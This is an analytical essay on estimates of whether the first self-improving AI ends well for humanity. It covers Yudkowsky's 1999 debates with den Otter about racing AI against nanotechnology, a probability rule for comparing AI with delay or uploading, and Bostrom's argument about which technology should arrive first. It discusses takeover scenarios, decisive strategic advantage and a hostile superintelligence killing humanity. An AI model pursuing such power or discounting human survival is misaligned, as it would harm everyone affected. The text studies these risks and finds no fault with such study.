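# The odds that a first self-improving AI turns out well for humanity, and the case for AI over its alternatives

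## What is being estimated, and against which alternatives

A self-improving AI can redesign itself, so that each improvement helps it make the next. Since the late 1990s, philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters have tried to estimate how likely humanity is to survive the creation of the first one, and whether building it gives civilisation better or worse prospects than the alternatives. Their answers range from near-certain disaster to fairly good odds. Part of that spread reflects real disagreement about AI, but a good deal of it comes from people answering different questions or comparing AI with different alternatives.

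### Why the first one might matter so much

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good (1966), who defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. Its successor could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that such a machine is the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. *All quotes from Irving John Good*, at organism.earth, also includes his line that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. Good was already comparing outcomes with and without the machine, and he thought humanity's prospects were worse without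 it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, later coined the term "seed AI" for the system that starts this process, according to the *Seed AI* entry on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate has taken place. The process might lead to superintelligence, an intellect far better than humans at nearly every cognitive task. The problem of making an AI pursue what its makers or humanity intend is called alignment; early texts use the term "Friendly AI".

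The usual reason for thinking the first such system would be decisive is that it may gain power faster than anyone can notice a mistake and correct it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, gives rough figures for how fast research could accelerate. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. On the trends of early 2025, the cost of running an AI model of given ability fell about tenfold each year while the hardware available to run such models grew about 2.5-fold, so the number of "AI researchers" the world could run would grow about 25-fold a year. Once AI research effort matches human research effort, the total would rise sharply, and Forethought expects a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. This extrapolation assumes that the trends hold until that point. Forethought also expects slower gains in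 fields that depend on expensive or slow experiments.

People and institutions would not speed up to match the technology. Forethought suggests imagining the technological change of 1925 to 2025 if everyone had been awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. Societies mostly learn by trial and error over years, and they would have no time for that in such a world.

Experts surveyed a decade earlier gave the fastest version of this scenario low odds. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a reposting of a 2014 survey, asked them to suppose that machines could already do most human jobs as well as a typical person, and then to estimate how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 75%, and a transition that took thirty years would leave a lot of time to correct mistakes.

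Speed also matters because of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepted that very fast change could produce such a lead, especially if it took the world by surprise. Without fast change, he saw little reason to think AI exceptional. Even a thousandfold rise in productivity, he wrote, would leave a billion-dollar project smaller than the world's militaries. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, used historical cases to argue that one project could gain such a lead even in a gradual transition, but he later added a note that his argument had "made a big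 mistake".

The claim that the first self-improving AI settles everything is a contested premise. If it is true, the odds of a good outcome depend mostly on how well one system turns out, but if power stays spread among many systems and people, the odds depend on many decisions over time, some of which people could reverse. Forethought objects on similar grounds to the "all or nothing" view, on which humanity either fails at alignment and loses control for good, or succeeds and lets AI solve the rest. An aligned AI could still help a small group seize power, or could put new weapons into circulation before anyone has agreed on how to control them.

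### Four quantities

A good outcome means that humanity survives and keeps a future it would endorse, which takes more than a well-behaved machine. The opposite is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People in the field often give their personal probability that AI causes one, informally called p(doom). But as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* noted in September 2026, some of them mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Someone who means extinction can give a low p(doom) and still expect a future that nobody would want. Subtracting their figure from 100% gives the chance that humanity survives, and the chance of a good outcome may be much lower.

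Even with the outcome fixed, four different probabilities are in play.

One question is whether anyone will build such an AI at all. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen estimated something close to this by multiplying the chance of human-level AI within a hundred years, the chance that, if so, machines rapidly raise their own intelligence, and the chance that, if that also happens, the world is transformed beyond recognition. With the widest ranges he thought a reasonable person could hold, the product lies between 0.2% and just over 70%. More moderate ranges give roughly 1% to 50%. The estimate doesn't cover whether the transformed world would be a good one, so an enthusiast and a pessimist could agree on it.

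Another quantity to estimate is the chance of a good outcome if someone does build it. This estimate is conditional, and confusing it with an unconditional one can make compatible figures seem contradictory. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, Stephen McAleese (2022) cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 10% for an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the 21st century, then gives 50% as his own guess for a superintelligence created in 2022. The figures are compatible because Ord's covers a century in which superintelligence might never arrive and in which people put serious effort into making it safe, while McAleese's assumes that it arrives at once, with little of the safety work done.

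Humanity's overall odds of survival depend on every danger, whether or not it involves AI. McAleese works with the opposite probability, which he calls total existential risk. This is the cumulative probability of an existential catastrophe from any source. AI can seem less important when its risk is considered as part of this total. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) argues that engineered diseases may threaten civilisation so severely that a superintelligence would add little risk. Suppose, for illustration, that other dangers have a 50% chance of destroying humanity before any superintelligence appears, and that the superintelligence would have a 40% chance of doing so if humanity survived until then. The superintelligence adds only 20 percentage points to the total, because in half the cases humanity has already been destroyed. The weakness of the argument is that it treats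 superintelligence only as a threat. A well-aligned one might remove the danger from engineered diseases, which would make its arrival matter more.

Finally, there is the question of how much a particular action changes those overall odds. McAleese guesses that each year of alignment research lowers the risk from AI by about one percentage point. A year's delay also leaves humanity exposed to asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural dangers for another year, which by Ord's figures adds about 0.0001 of a percentage point. Delay therefore removes far more risk than natural dangers add, but it would increase the total risk if all the other dangers together, including those that people create, added more than a point a year. The one-point figure assumes steady progress over about fifty years on a problem nobody has solved, but the calculation has the right form because it compares the risk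 that delay removes with the risk it adds.

The choice between AI and an alternative depends on humanity's overall odds and how the choice would change them. Calculating those odds requires both the chance that someone builds the AI and the chance that it then goes well, but neither is enough on its own to decide between the options.

### The alternatives

The meaning of "something else" has changed over the years. For Yudkowsky in 1999, it was chiefly molecular nanotechnology arriving before AI. This meant hypothetical machines that build things atom by atom and might copy themselves. It was what would happen if AI came too late, and nobody proposed it as a better plan.

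Other writers have looked for a safer way to reach greater intelligence. Whole brain emulation, or uploading, would run a detailed copy of a particular human brain on a computer, so that the first minds smarter than ordinary people would start with human values and habits. Intelligence enhancement would make people smarter by biological or technical means. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, but Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, with a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide the transition.

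Enhancement in that proposal is a form of delay that ends with better-prepared people. The most modest alternative is simple delay, which means building the same kind of AI later, when alignment research has advanced further. The most radical is never to build superintelligence. Bostrom objects to treating this as the safe baseline because a world without superintelligence has its own dangers, which he expects to grow. He sees the choice as one between "different risky trajectories".

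### A rule for comparing them

Three numbers are enough to set any of these alternatives beside AI. Let *p* be the chance of a good outcome if people build the AI now. Let *s* be the chance that civilisation survives the wait for the other route, and *q* the chance that the other route, once reached, ends well. A good outcome by the other route requires both surviving the wait and succeeding at the end of it, so its probability is *s* times *q*. The alternative is better when

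*s* × *q* > *p*

A pessimist about AI might put *p* at 0.10. Suppose he also gives civilisation a 1% chance of lasting until the alternative is ready (*s* = 0.01), and the alternative a 90% chance of going well if it does (*q* = 0.9). The product is 0.009, so AI is still about eleven times as likely to turn out well as waiting. If instead *s* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.6, the product is 0.48, and waiting is nearly five times as likely to turn out well as AI. A low *p* is therefore compatible with either hurrying or a ban, and anyone arguing for one of them also needs to estimate *s* and *q*. A high *p* does not settle the matter either. With *p* at 0.80, an alternative with *s* = 0.95 and *q* = 0.9 is slightly better, at 0.855.

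The letters mean slightly different things for different alternatives. With delay, *q* is the chance that the later AI goes well, so the question is whether the improvement from *p* to *q* makes up for the danger of waiting. The same holds for emulation and enhancement if the emulated or enhanced people go on to build a superintelligence, as many advocates of these alternatives expect. If humanity never builds one, the wait has no natural end, so one has to pick a horizon, take *s* as the chance of surviving until then, and take *q* as the chance that the world still has a future it would endorse.

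The rule treats the choice as though one person could make it for everybody. In practice a government or a company can only shift the chance that the world takes one path or the other. Write *a* for the chance that someone builds the AI now. Humanity's overall odds of a good outcome are then

*a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × *s* × *q*

In the case where AI is much worse than the alternatives, with *a* at 0.9, this comes to 0.138. A treaty that lowered *a* to 0.8 would raise it to 0.176, a gain of 3.8 percentage points. Safety work that raised *p* from 0.10 to 0.15, with *a* still at 0.9, would add 4.5 points. So someone who thinks waiting is much the better option can still do more good by improving the AI that people are going to build anyway. In the case where AI is better than the alternatives, the same treaty would do slight harm.

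The rule doesn't account for who gets to enjoy the good outcome. It gives the same score to success this decade and success in a century, although nearly everyone now alive would be dead before the second. On a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, that difference matters enormously and may justify a larger risk from AI. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found, to its author's surprise, that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take even larger risks.

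### What kind of probability this is

Estimates of *p* are subjective probabilities, or degrees of belief, and people with the same evidence can hold different ones. Nobody can measure *p* by counting. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) contrasts the physical chance that a radioactive atom decays in the next minute with a person's assessment of whether one football team will beat another. Estimates about the first self-improving AI are like the football assessment.

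A measured frequency is the share of cases in which something happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* points out that a coin tossed exactly once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, however fair it is, and that a coin never tossed has no frequency at all. The first self-improving AI is also a single case, since it can arrive only once. Some frequency theorists, notably Richard von Mises, held that talk of probability has no meaning for a single case.

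People who find degrees of belief meaningful usually explain them through betting. To believe something to degree 0.10 is to consider 10 pence a fair price for a ticket that pays a pound if it is true. Taken literally, this works badly for the end of the world, because it is hard to see how a winner could collect. A man in Britain placed such a bet during the solar eclipse of August 1999, which would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. The usual fix is to ask only what price a person considers fair, whether or not he ever buys the ticket.

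A person's subjective probabilities still have to be consistent with one another, or a bettor could sell him a set of bets on which he is certain to lose. Someone who accepts the figures in the example above (0.9 for *a*, 0.10 for *p*, 0.8 for *s* and 0.6 for *q*) is committed to overall odds of about 14%. If he also puts humanity's chances at 50%, he has to change at least one of his numbers, though consistency alone does not tell him which.

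## Yudkowsky's 1999 estimates and the race against nanotechnology

In 1999 Yudkowsky, who was nineteen when the year began, thought a superintelligence was about as likely to be bad for humanity as good, and he wanted to build one as fast as possible. He defended both positions on the Extropians list, an email forum that Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes as the birthplace of today's transhumanist futurism. He wanted to move quickly despite those odds because he believed molecular nanotechnology would probably destroy the world within about fifteen years unless AI arrived first.

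### What the numbers measure

Yudkowsky's earliest figure comes from a reply by his most persistent critic on the list, who wrote as "den Otter". On 25 March, den Otter (1999) quoted Yudkowsky in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* as giving humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less". Yudkowsky thought 2020 was the most realistic date for a seed AI to become superintelligent, but he expected "nanowar", a war fought with molecular nanotechnology, before 2015. On the most optimistic schedule, his own AI project would finish in 2006, but the war could come as early as 2003.

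The 30% is therefore an estimate of humanity's overall odds, including the danger from nanotechnology. It is less clear what Yudkowsky counted as "making it". He added that he could not be picky about which kind of Singularity he accepted (the list used "Singularity" to mean the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence), so he may have meant only the chance that some superintelligence would appear before the war.

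Yudkowsky (1999) gave his best-known estimate on 1 August, in *Re: IA vs. AI*. He told den Otter that asking him whether superintelligences would be benevolent was no better than flipping a coin. He put the probability at 50%, though on some days he put it at 10%, 30% or 70%. Even on the 10% days, he wrote, AI was "still humanity's best chance for survival". The estimate assumes that a superintelligence exists and leaves out the chance that nanotechnology destroys the world first.

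Yudkowsky chose 50% because he had evidence for both outcomes. He expected people to be like insects to a superintelligence, which would have none of the emotions that make humans cooperate. But he was 95% certain that humanity was not the first intelligent species in the universe, since some visible galaxies are far older than ours. If superintelligences wanted matter, one should have consumed the Earth already, and if they were helpful for reasons people could understand, one should have sent help. Neither had happened, so he concluded that he was missing something basic and set the odds at 50% to reflect that uncertainty.

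In October another member, Xiaoguang Li, doubted that creating a superintelligence would improve humanity's chances, and thought it more than 99% likely that people would be insignificant to it. Yudkowsky replied on 21 October, in *The next 100 months*, that he would not put the odds below 10% or above 60%, and that he could be wrong in either direction. Li had asked about humanity surviving a Singularity, so this range is again conditional on one happening. It covers nearly all the estimates Yudkowsky had given in August.

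None of these conditional figures measured the chance of success by his own standards. In the August message he wrote that it was not his job to care whether humanity survived, only to know whether his plans put him in conflict with people who did care. He thought humans had no idea what was ultimately worth doing, but a superintelligence could find out. He would not mind being exterminated if it then had no use for humans.

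Yudkowsky (2000) formalised this standard in *The Plan to Singularity*, a strategy document he announced on the list on 1 January 2000, with 2010 as the target date for a seed AI. He defined success as the existence of at least one smarter-than-human being with enough power to prevent catastrophe and take the next step. Failure was any event that sterilised the Earth and destroyed all intelligent life in the Solar System. Under this definition, a superintelligence that killed every human would not count as failure, because the superintelligence itself would survive. He allowed that billions of deaths would probably be "at least a partial failure", since he thought most of his readers wanted to share the Singularity with as many people as possible.

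### Why nanoweapons would not stay unused

The case for hurrying depends on how dangerous the world would be without AI. Den Otter pointed out that nobody had fought a nuclear war in the fifty years since the bomb, and called this a good precedent. Yudkowsky replied that nuclear weapons had gone unused because of features that nanoweapons would lack.

Only two countries had enough nuclear weapons to damage the whole planet, so their arsenals balanced each other. Building an arsenal took years and a lot of money, and other countries could see it happening. The two arsenals had also grown gradually, so an attack at any stage would have met roughly equal retaliation. Nuclear weapons also do not copy themselves. With mature nanotechnology, he argued, one person in a laboratory could go from a single working unit to a complete arsenal in hours. There would be too many possible attackers for a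 balance of power, and whoever struck first might win outright.

Yudkowsky had already described another danger in *Re: Major Technologies* in January 1999. A nuclear power might attack if it saw that a rival was close to building nanoweapons, so nanotechnology could cause a catastrophe before anyone had a working nanoweapon.

Others shared his fears. An analysis in the archives of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, describes an arms race in which warning times shrink, older weapons become vulnerable, and countries lose confidence in their ability to retaliate. IEET's *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* argues that countries that can make everything they need at home will trade less, and so have less reason to stay on good terms.

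One list member, paul@i2.to, suggested developing nanotechnology in the open, as Yudkowsky wanted to do with AI, so that secretive governments and companies would not control it. If Yudkowsky was right about the weapons, open development would have made matters worse by giving more people access to them.

Another member, Billy Brown, raised two better objections in the January exchange. He said that people at Foresight had thought hard about preventing accidents with self-copying machines. He also argued that a nuclear war, even one provoked by nanotechnology, would set industry back to its level before the Second World War for a couple of decades, after which the Singularity would still come. Yudkowsky accepted that defensive machines might stop malfunctioning ones, but thought military designs would get through every time. He guessed that after a nuclear war nanotechnology would come back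 faster than the internet, which his AI project needed, so he counted such a war as a loss even if most people survived it.

The weak point is his certainty about the result. In the Plan he admits that he found the descent into chaos hard to picture and could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would pass through or how long each would take. He thought most people would probably be casualties, and saw a "significant probability" that humanity would be wiped out. Yet he also writes that the future, if nobody intervened, "ends with the world being destroyed". A significant probability of extinction is a good reason to worry about nanotechnology, but a much weaker reason to accept a 90% chance of a hostile superintelligence.

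### The "current rate" dates

Yudkowsky called the skill of choosing between possible futures "navigation", and an appendix to the Plan describes the method. Each action gives every possible future some probability. An action's total is the sum of those probabilities, each multiplied by the value of its future, and navigation means choosing the action with the highest total.

In his illustration, one action has a 30% chance of leading to nanowar and a 50% chance of leading to the Singularity, while another has chances of 20% and 45%. If the Singularity is worth 100 points and every other future is worth nothing, the first action scores higher, 50 to 45. If nanowar is instead worth minus 100, the second scores higher, 25 to 20. The better action therefore depends on how bad one thinks nanowar would be.

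Yudkowsky said he never did this arithmetic for real decisions. He thought it was enough to get the relative quantities right to within a factor of ten, and he warned against relying on the method when small changes in the assumptions would change the advice.

To find out which technologies mattered, Yudkowsky estimated the year each one would arrive if work on it continued at the present pace and none of the others arrived first to speed it up. He called this "Current Rate No Singularity" time and used it to spot deadlines.

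| Technology | "Current rate" date in the Plan |
|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | 2010, or earlier |
| Self-improving AI | 2020 |
| Uploading | 2040 |
| Uploading available to everyone | 2060 |

In a 1995 magazine article, the engineer Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology, predicted that it would arrive in 2015. Yudkowsky combined such guesses with later developments and estimated a 95% chance that it would arrive between 2002 and 2020, with a 50% chance by 2012. Reports of breakthroughs and large investments then persuaded him to move the 50% date to 2010 or earlier.

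On these dates nanotechnology would arrive first unless someone changed the order. AI was ten years behind, but Yudkowsky thought it would be relatively easy to speed up. He planned to publish the core of an AI system as open-source software, show companies that it made programming cheaper, and let the resulting industry do most of the development, much as thousands of separate efforts had built the World Wide Web. Uploading was thirty years behind and much harder to speed up.

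Yudkowsky expected uploading to arrive after nanoweapons, a problem that more money would not solve. In his October message, he described uploading as extremely advanced nanotechnology combined with extremely advanced cognitive science, and reckoned that any technology capable of uploading a person would already have been capable of destroying the planet for years. The 2040 date, however, is for uploading without the help of nanotechnology. The two claims are consistent if nanotechnology would bring uploading sooner than 2040, but still after nanoweapons, and if uploading without it would come long after them.

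In the last step of his argument, Yudkowsky addressed people who agreed that the world needed a superintelligence but wanted it to begin as an uploaded human. He doubted that the starting point made much difference. He argued that even if uploaded people were likely to be nicer, their supporters should not sabotage AI, because a fight between the two camps would reduce both sides' chances of success and make nanowar more likely.

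This is right only if AI is not too dangerous. Suppose AI has a 35% chance of arriving before the war and uploading has a 1% chance, and that sabotaging AI changes these to 25% and 2%. Suppose also that uploading always ends well. If AI ends well half the time, sabotage lowers the chance of a good outcome from 18.5% to 14.5%. If AI ends well only one time in ten, the chance is 4.5% with or without sabotage. If AI is less likely than that to end well, sabotage improves the odds. The advice not to fight depends on how likely AI is to be benevolent, the estimate Yudkowsky was least sure of.

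### Den Otter's objections

Den Otter had started the summer's argument by saying that building a superintelligence and hoping it would be benevolent was reckless to the point of suicide. Yudkowsky answered that he had used nearly the same words about trying to slow the Singularity. Den Otter agreed that both courses were extremely risky, but he thought the Singularity was far more destructive and compared causing one to using a nuclear weapon against a riot.

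Den Otter's alternative was to develop uploading and then upload everyone in the project at once. He proposed testing the procedure on animals of increasing complexity and then on human volunteers, since a method that worked on an ape would most likely work on a person. He hoped the risk could be small if the original brain stayed intact and the process was reversible. Yudkowsky thought this badly underestimated the difficulty. His date of 2040 was for scanning a single person, at the cost of a Manhattan Project, by a method that destroyed the brain. He put a reversible procedure for a large group nearer 2060. He also expected that safely making an uploaded person superintelligent would require a superintelligence's help.

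Den Otter raised the sharpest objection, which was about the odds. He asked whether anyone would step into a machine that kills its user 90% of the time and gives total bliss the other 10%, and said a rational person would look for something better. Yudkowsky replied that den Otter had not offered him anything better, but had asked him to accept a 1% chance of success instead.

Den Otter called the 1% estimate pessimistic and said AI researchers were partly to blame for it, since human enhancement could become the likelier path if enough of them changed sides. This is a fair objection to any forecast that depends on what the forecaster does. Yudkowsky answered that no number of converts could close a gap of twenty years or more. He supported intelligence enhancement and offered to help with it, partly because he expected enhanced people to work on AI.

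Den Otter and Yudkowsky also disagreed about who would survive each disaster. Den Otter argued that a malevolent superintelligence would kill everyone, while most people would survive a nuclear war and some might survive a nanotechnological one, either by fighting self-copying machines with defensive machines or by already living in space. Yudkowsky saw little difference between vaporising the Earth and "just toasting it to charcoal". He rated AI and nanotechnology as equally destructive weapons, except that an AI could have a conscience.

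If den Otter was right about survivors, AI looks worse than it does in Yudkowsky's account, because a nanowar might leave people who could try again. Yudkowsky's own later plans give this some support, since they imply that humanity could survive losing the race to nanotechnology, though the danger would be great. When den Otter suggested in March that people should escape to Mars, Yudkowsky put the chance of this working at effectively zero. But by January 2000 the Plan contained a fallback for the case where nanotechnology came first, and self-sustaining "survival stations" in space were a major part of it. He also proposed what he considered the single most effective preparation, which was to design in advance a cruder seed AI that could run as soon as nanotechnology produced powerful enough computers.

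Some of den Otter's case was purely personal. He would accept only a Singularity in which he himself became superintelligent, and thought a rational person would make almost any sacrifice to delay it until that was possible. Yudkowsky answered that if only one person could win, everyone would sabotage everyone else, and den Otter's chance of winning would be at most one in a hundred.

They disagreed in the same way about time. Den Otter said that if death was the most likely outcome, ten more years of life mattered. Yudkowsky calculated that humanity had lived about five trillion person-years so far, so another decade for six billion people would add only about 1%. He then noted that den Otter was calculating for one person. For someone with forty years left, a decade is a quarter of their remaining life.

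By January 2000 den Otter was willing to assume, for lack of evidence either way, a 50% chance that AI would cause human extinction. "That's good enough for me!" Yudkowsky replied. He argued that there was an even chance that superintelligences would be kind. If they were not, becoming one would probably not help a person, since the change might destroy his concern for himself as easily as his concern for others. Yudkowsky also argued that writing an AI together was far more feasible than winning a race to be uploaded, and that without any superintelligence, a nanowar would wipe everyone out.

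### The 1999 figures in the comparison rule

In the exchange about the machine that kills 90% of its users, den Otter's 10% and Yudkowsky's 1% are estimates of different things. Den Otter's is the chance of a good outcome once a superintelligence exists, while Yudkowsky's is the chance that the whole uploading plan succeeds, including the race against nanotechnology. A fair comparison of AI and uploading must also include the chance that AI loses that race.

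Yudkowsky gave a figure for that in the same message. Trying to finish a 2020 technology before a 2015 one, he said, his chance of success was "dropping into the 30s". If AI has a 35% chance of arriving first and a 50% chance of being benevolent, then

*p* = 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175

Yudkowsky gave both numbers in his message but did not multiply them. On these estimates, the chance that humanity survives and prospers is about one in six through AI and one in a hundred through uploading, where *s* × *q* = 0.01, so AI is seventeen times better. On the days when he gave benevolence only a 10% chance, the chance through AI, *p*, falls to 0.035, which is still three and a half times better. The two routes are equal when the probability of benevolence is about 3%.

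So his claim that AI was the best chance even at 10% follows from his numbers, but by his own standard it was less certain than he made it sound. He trusted such comparisons when the quantities were right to within a factor of ten, and an error that large could eliminate a ratio of three and a half.

Nearly all of the advantage comes from *s*, the chance of surviving the wait. The Plan put the midpoint for uploading at 2040 and left at most a 5% chance that nanotechnology would arrive outside 2002 to 2020. If nanotechnology meant the end of humanity, humanity had less than a 5% chance of reaching 2040, so a 1% chance of a successful upload is about what one would expect. The 1% therefore depends mostly on the nanotechnology forecast and little on uploading itself.

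The January 2000 dates also worsened AI's chances. Nanotechnology was now expected in 2010 rather than 2015, so AI had to make up ten years instead of five, and Yudkowsky feared the real deadline might be nearer 2005. He called finishing by then "damned tenuous". After that, a chance of 30-odd percent was hard to justify. The comparison still favoured AI, because earlier nanotechnology reduced uploading's chances even more, but humanity's overall odds were lower than the August figures imply.

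### The forecast fails

Nanoweapons had not arrived by 2020, when Yudkowsky's 95% range ended, and in 2026 nobody can build the general-purpose, self-copying machines he had in mind. His later revision moved the estimate in the wrong direction, since his own date of 2010 was further off than Drexler's 2015.

The forecast of a nanotechnology war failed because the weapons were never built, so luck in avoiding their use can't explain the failure. A quiet year isn't always evidence against a predicted war, since people can survive a dangerous period by luck, and den Otter's fifty years without a nuclear war may have been partly luck. The argument that deterrence would break down once nanotechnology weapons existed is still untested.

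If Yudkowsky's project had produced a superintelligence in 2005, he would have taken what he estimated to be a 50% risk of disaster to escape a danger from nanotechnology that had still not appeared two decades later.

The comparison changes considerably with more realistic dates. An illustrative calculation might use a 0.95 chance of surviving until 2020, the date for AI, and a 0.8 chance of surviving until 2040, the date for uploading. If both kinds of superintelligence have an even chance of being benevolent, AI is slightly ahead, with a 0.475 chance of a good outcome against 0.40 for uploading. If AI has only the 10% chance of being benevolent that den Otter gave it, its figure falls to 0.095, while uploading stays at 0.40, more than four times higher. Without the nanotechnology deadline, then, the decision depends on whether minds that start out human are safer. Yudkowsky treated that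 question as secondary because he thought there was no time for it to matter.

Yudkowsky's argument about the order of technologies is stronger. By his dates, AI would come twenty years before uploading whatever happened to nanotechnology, so anyone who wanted uploading first would have to hold AI back everywhere for those twenty years. He thought this impossible because AI would keep getting easier to build until a single person could do it. Den Otter never explained how such a delay would work, and the illustrative 0.8 for uploading depends on the unstated assumption that someone had achieved it.

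### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky abandoned the plan for a different reason, well before the forecast had run out. In 1999 he had treated benevolence mainly as a fact about superintelligence that people would discover. He told Li that if benevolent superintelligences were possible at all, it would be because nothing stood in their way, not because of heroic effort. He told Billy Brown that keeping a seed AI sane was mostly a matter of "not doing stupid things", and that he had already written down most of the major precautions.

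This rested on the idea that sufficiently intelligent minds reach the same conclusions wherever they start. On 25 March 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that he and another list member would do nothing irrevocable until they were intelligent enough to have found the same truth from any starting ideas. He acknowledged that a superintelligence might remain sensitive to its initial conditions, but he worried more that a newly enhanced human or young AI would run amok before becoming superintelligent.

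If a superintelligence's benevolence is a fixed fact, waiting only adds danger. One built in 2030 has the same chance of being kind as one built in 2010, but the world has spent twenty more years at risk. In the terms of the rule, *q* equals *p*, and *s* can only make things worse. This is why uncertainty about benevolence never led Yudkowsky to favor delay.

In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky treated benevolence as a problem for the designers to solve, and more time may help them solve it well. But he had not yet turned against racing in general. In the book's table of contents, he marks relinquishment (giving up a dangerous technology) with a minus sign and selective support for some technologies over others with a plus.

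Yudkowsky later rejected the idea that an AI's starting point doesn't affect the goals it ends up with. On his website he argues that minds able to modify themselves precisely will tend to preserve their original motivations, so the goals of the first mind to improve itself may determine the whole future. He also writes there that he considers everything he produced in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", which includes both the list messages and the Plan. In a series of autobiographical essays in 2008, he traced his earlier mistake to the belief that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and then do it.

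If the builders' work determines whether an AI is benevolent, *q* can be much higher than *p*, and a delay that people use well may be worth considerable danger. The coin-flip estimate, which reflected ignorance about how superintelligences behave in general, is no longer justified either. The new view implies odds far worse than one in two for an AI whose makers have not solved the design problem.

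The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky helped to found in July 2000, changed direction with him. He had planned it as a way to bring about the Singularity, but a later paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gives its aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky's present view is close to the opposite of his view in 1999. His book with Nate Soares is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a title that allows for no good outcome and that Aaronson, in a piece of the same name, calls "rather self-explanatory".

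## Bostrom's argument about which technology should arrive first

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, also concluded that if humanity has to face both superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology, it should face superintelligence first. He argued that an early superintelligence could help people survive nanotechnology, while early nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. His argument did not depend on Yudkowsky's forecast of an imminent nanotechnology war.

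### The 2002 estimate

Bostrom listed about twenty ways in which humanity could suffer an existential disaster and ranked the sudden ones roughly by probability. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth. In his subjective opinion, it would be "misguided" to put the overall probability of an existential disaster below 25%, and the best estimate might be considerably higher.

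He did not reach 25% by adding up the scenarios, and he gave no date by which the disaster would have happened. His definition of disaster is broad enough to include a future in which people live on but never develop into what he calls a posthuman civilisation, so a permanent halt to technology would count even if nobody died of it. The 25% also includes the danger from superintelligence, so it is not an estimate of the risk humanity faces without AI.

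Other estimates from the period specify a time span. Bostrom (2009) cites the philosopher John Leslie, who gave humanity a 30% chance of failing to survive the next five centuries. In his later paper *Existential Risk*, Bostrom describes estimates of 10–20% total existential risk this century as fairly typical among people who have studied the question. If the risk is the same every year, Leslie's figure is about 0.07% a year and the later ones are between 0.1% and 0.2%.

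### Why superintelligence should come before nanotechnology

Bostrom expected a destructive self-copying machine to be much easier to build than a defence against one, which would have to work like an immune system for the whole planet. There would therefore be a dangerous period between the first weapons and the first adequate defences. A superintelligence would shorten that period by speeding up nanotechnology as a whole. It could also advise governments on policy.

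Suppose that nanotechnology and superintelligence each have a 20% chance of destroying humanity when they arrive, and that a superintelligence that turned out well would cut the danger from nanotechnology to 2%. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) of surviving both. If superintelligence comes first, the chance is about 78% (0.8 × 0.98).

This advantage doesn't depend on how dangerous superintelligence is, as long as it is equally dangerous in either order. Bostrom wrote that its dangers are ones "we will have to face at some point no matter what". Even if so, people who face them later may be better prepared. If they used the extra years to reduce the risk of superintelligence from 20% to 2%, the two orders would be equally good. The 2002 argument leaves out this possibility, except that Bostrom says nanotechnology should perhaps come first in one case, because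 it would make uploading much easier.

He concentrated on the order in which technologies arrive because he doubted that anyone could stop a technology with large commercial potential. A ban on self-copying weapons would also have to be perfect, since a single breach could be fatal. But he thought people could influence how fast each technology developed. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones, a policy he called differential technological development. In biology, this would mean promoting vaccines and antiviral drugs while delaying biological weapons. He included superintelligence among the technologies to speed up.

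The premise about bans is weaker than it looks, because law and public opinion affect whether a technology is profitable. A ban that some developers evade can also delay a technology, which is useful if the delay makes it safer.

### Background risk and transition risk

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. A state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in its present condition. Asteroids are an example, since the chance of a strike is about twice as high over two centuries as over one. A step risk comes from moving to a new condition, and people incur it once. The first flight of a new aircraft is an example. Postponing the flight for a year doesn't make it more dangerous, and may make it safer if the engineers keep testing.

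In chapter 14 of his book, Bostrom repeats the case for developing superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology. *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's blog summary of the chapter, quotes him as expecting superintelligence to virtually eliminate natural risks such as asteroids and pandemics. He also expects it to make fewer mistakes with new technologies than people do. But in the same passage he calls the natural risks comparatively small over the relevant period, which makes them a weaker reason to hurry.

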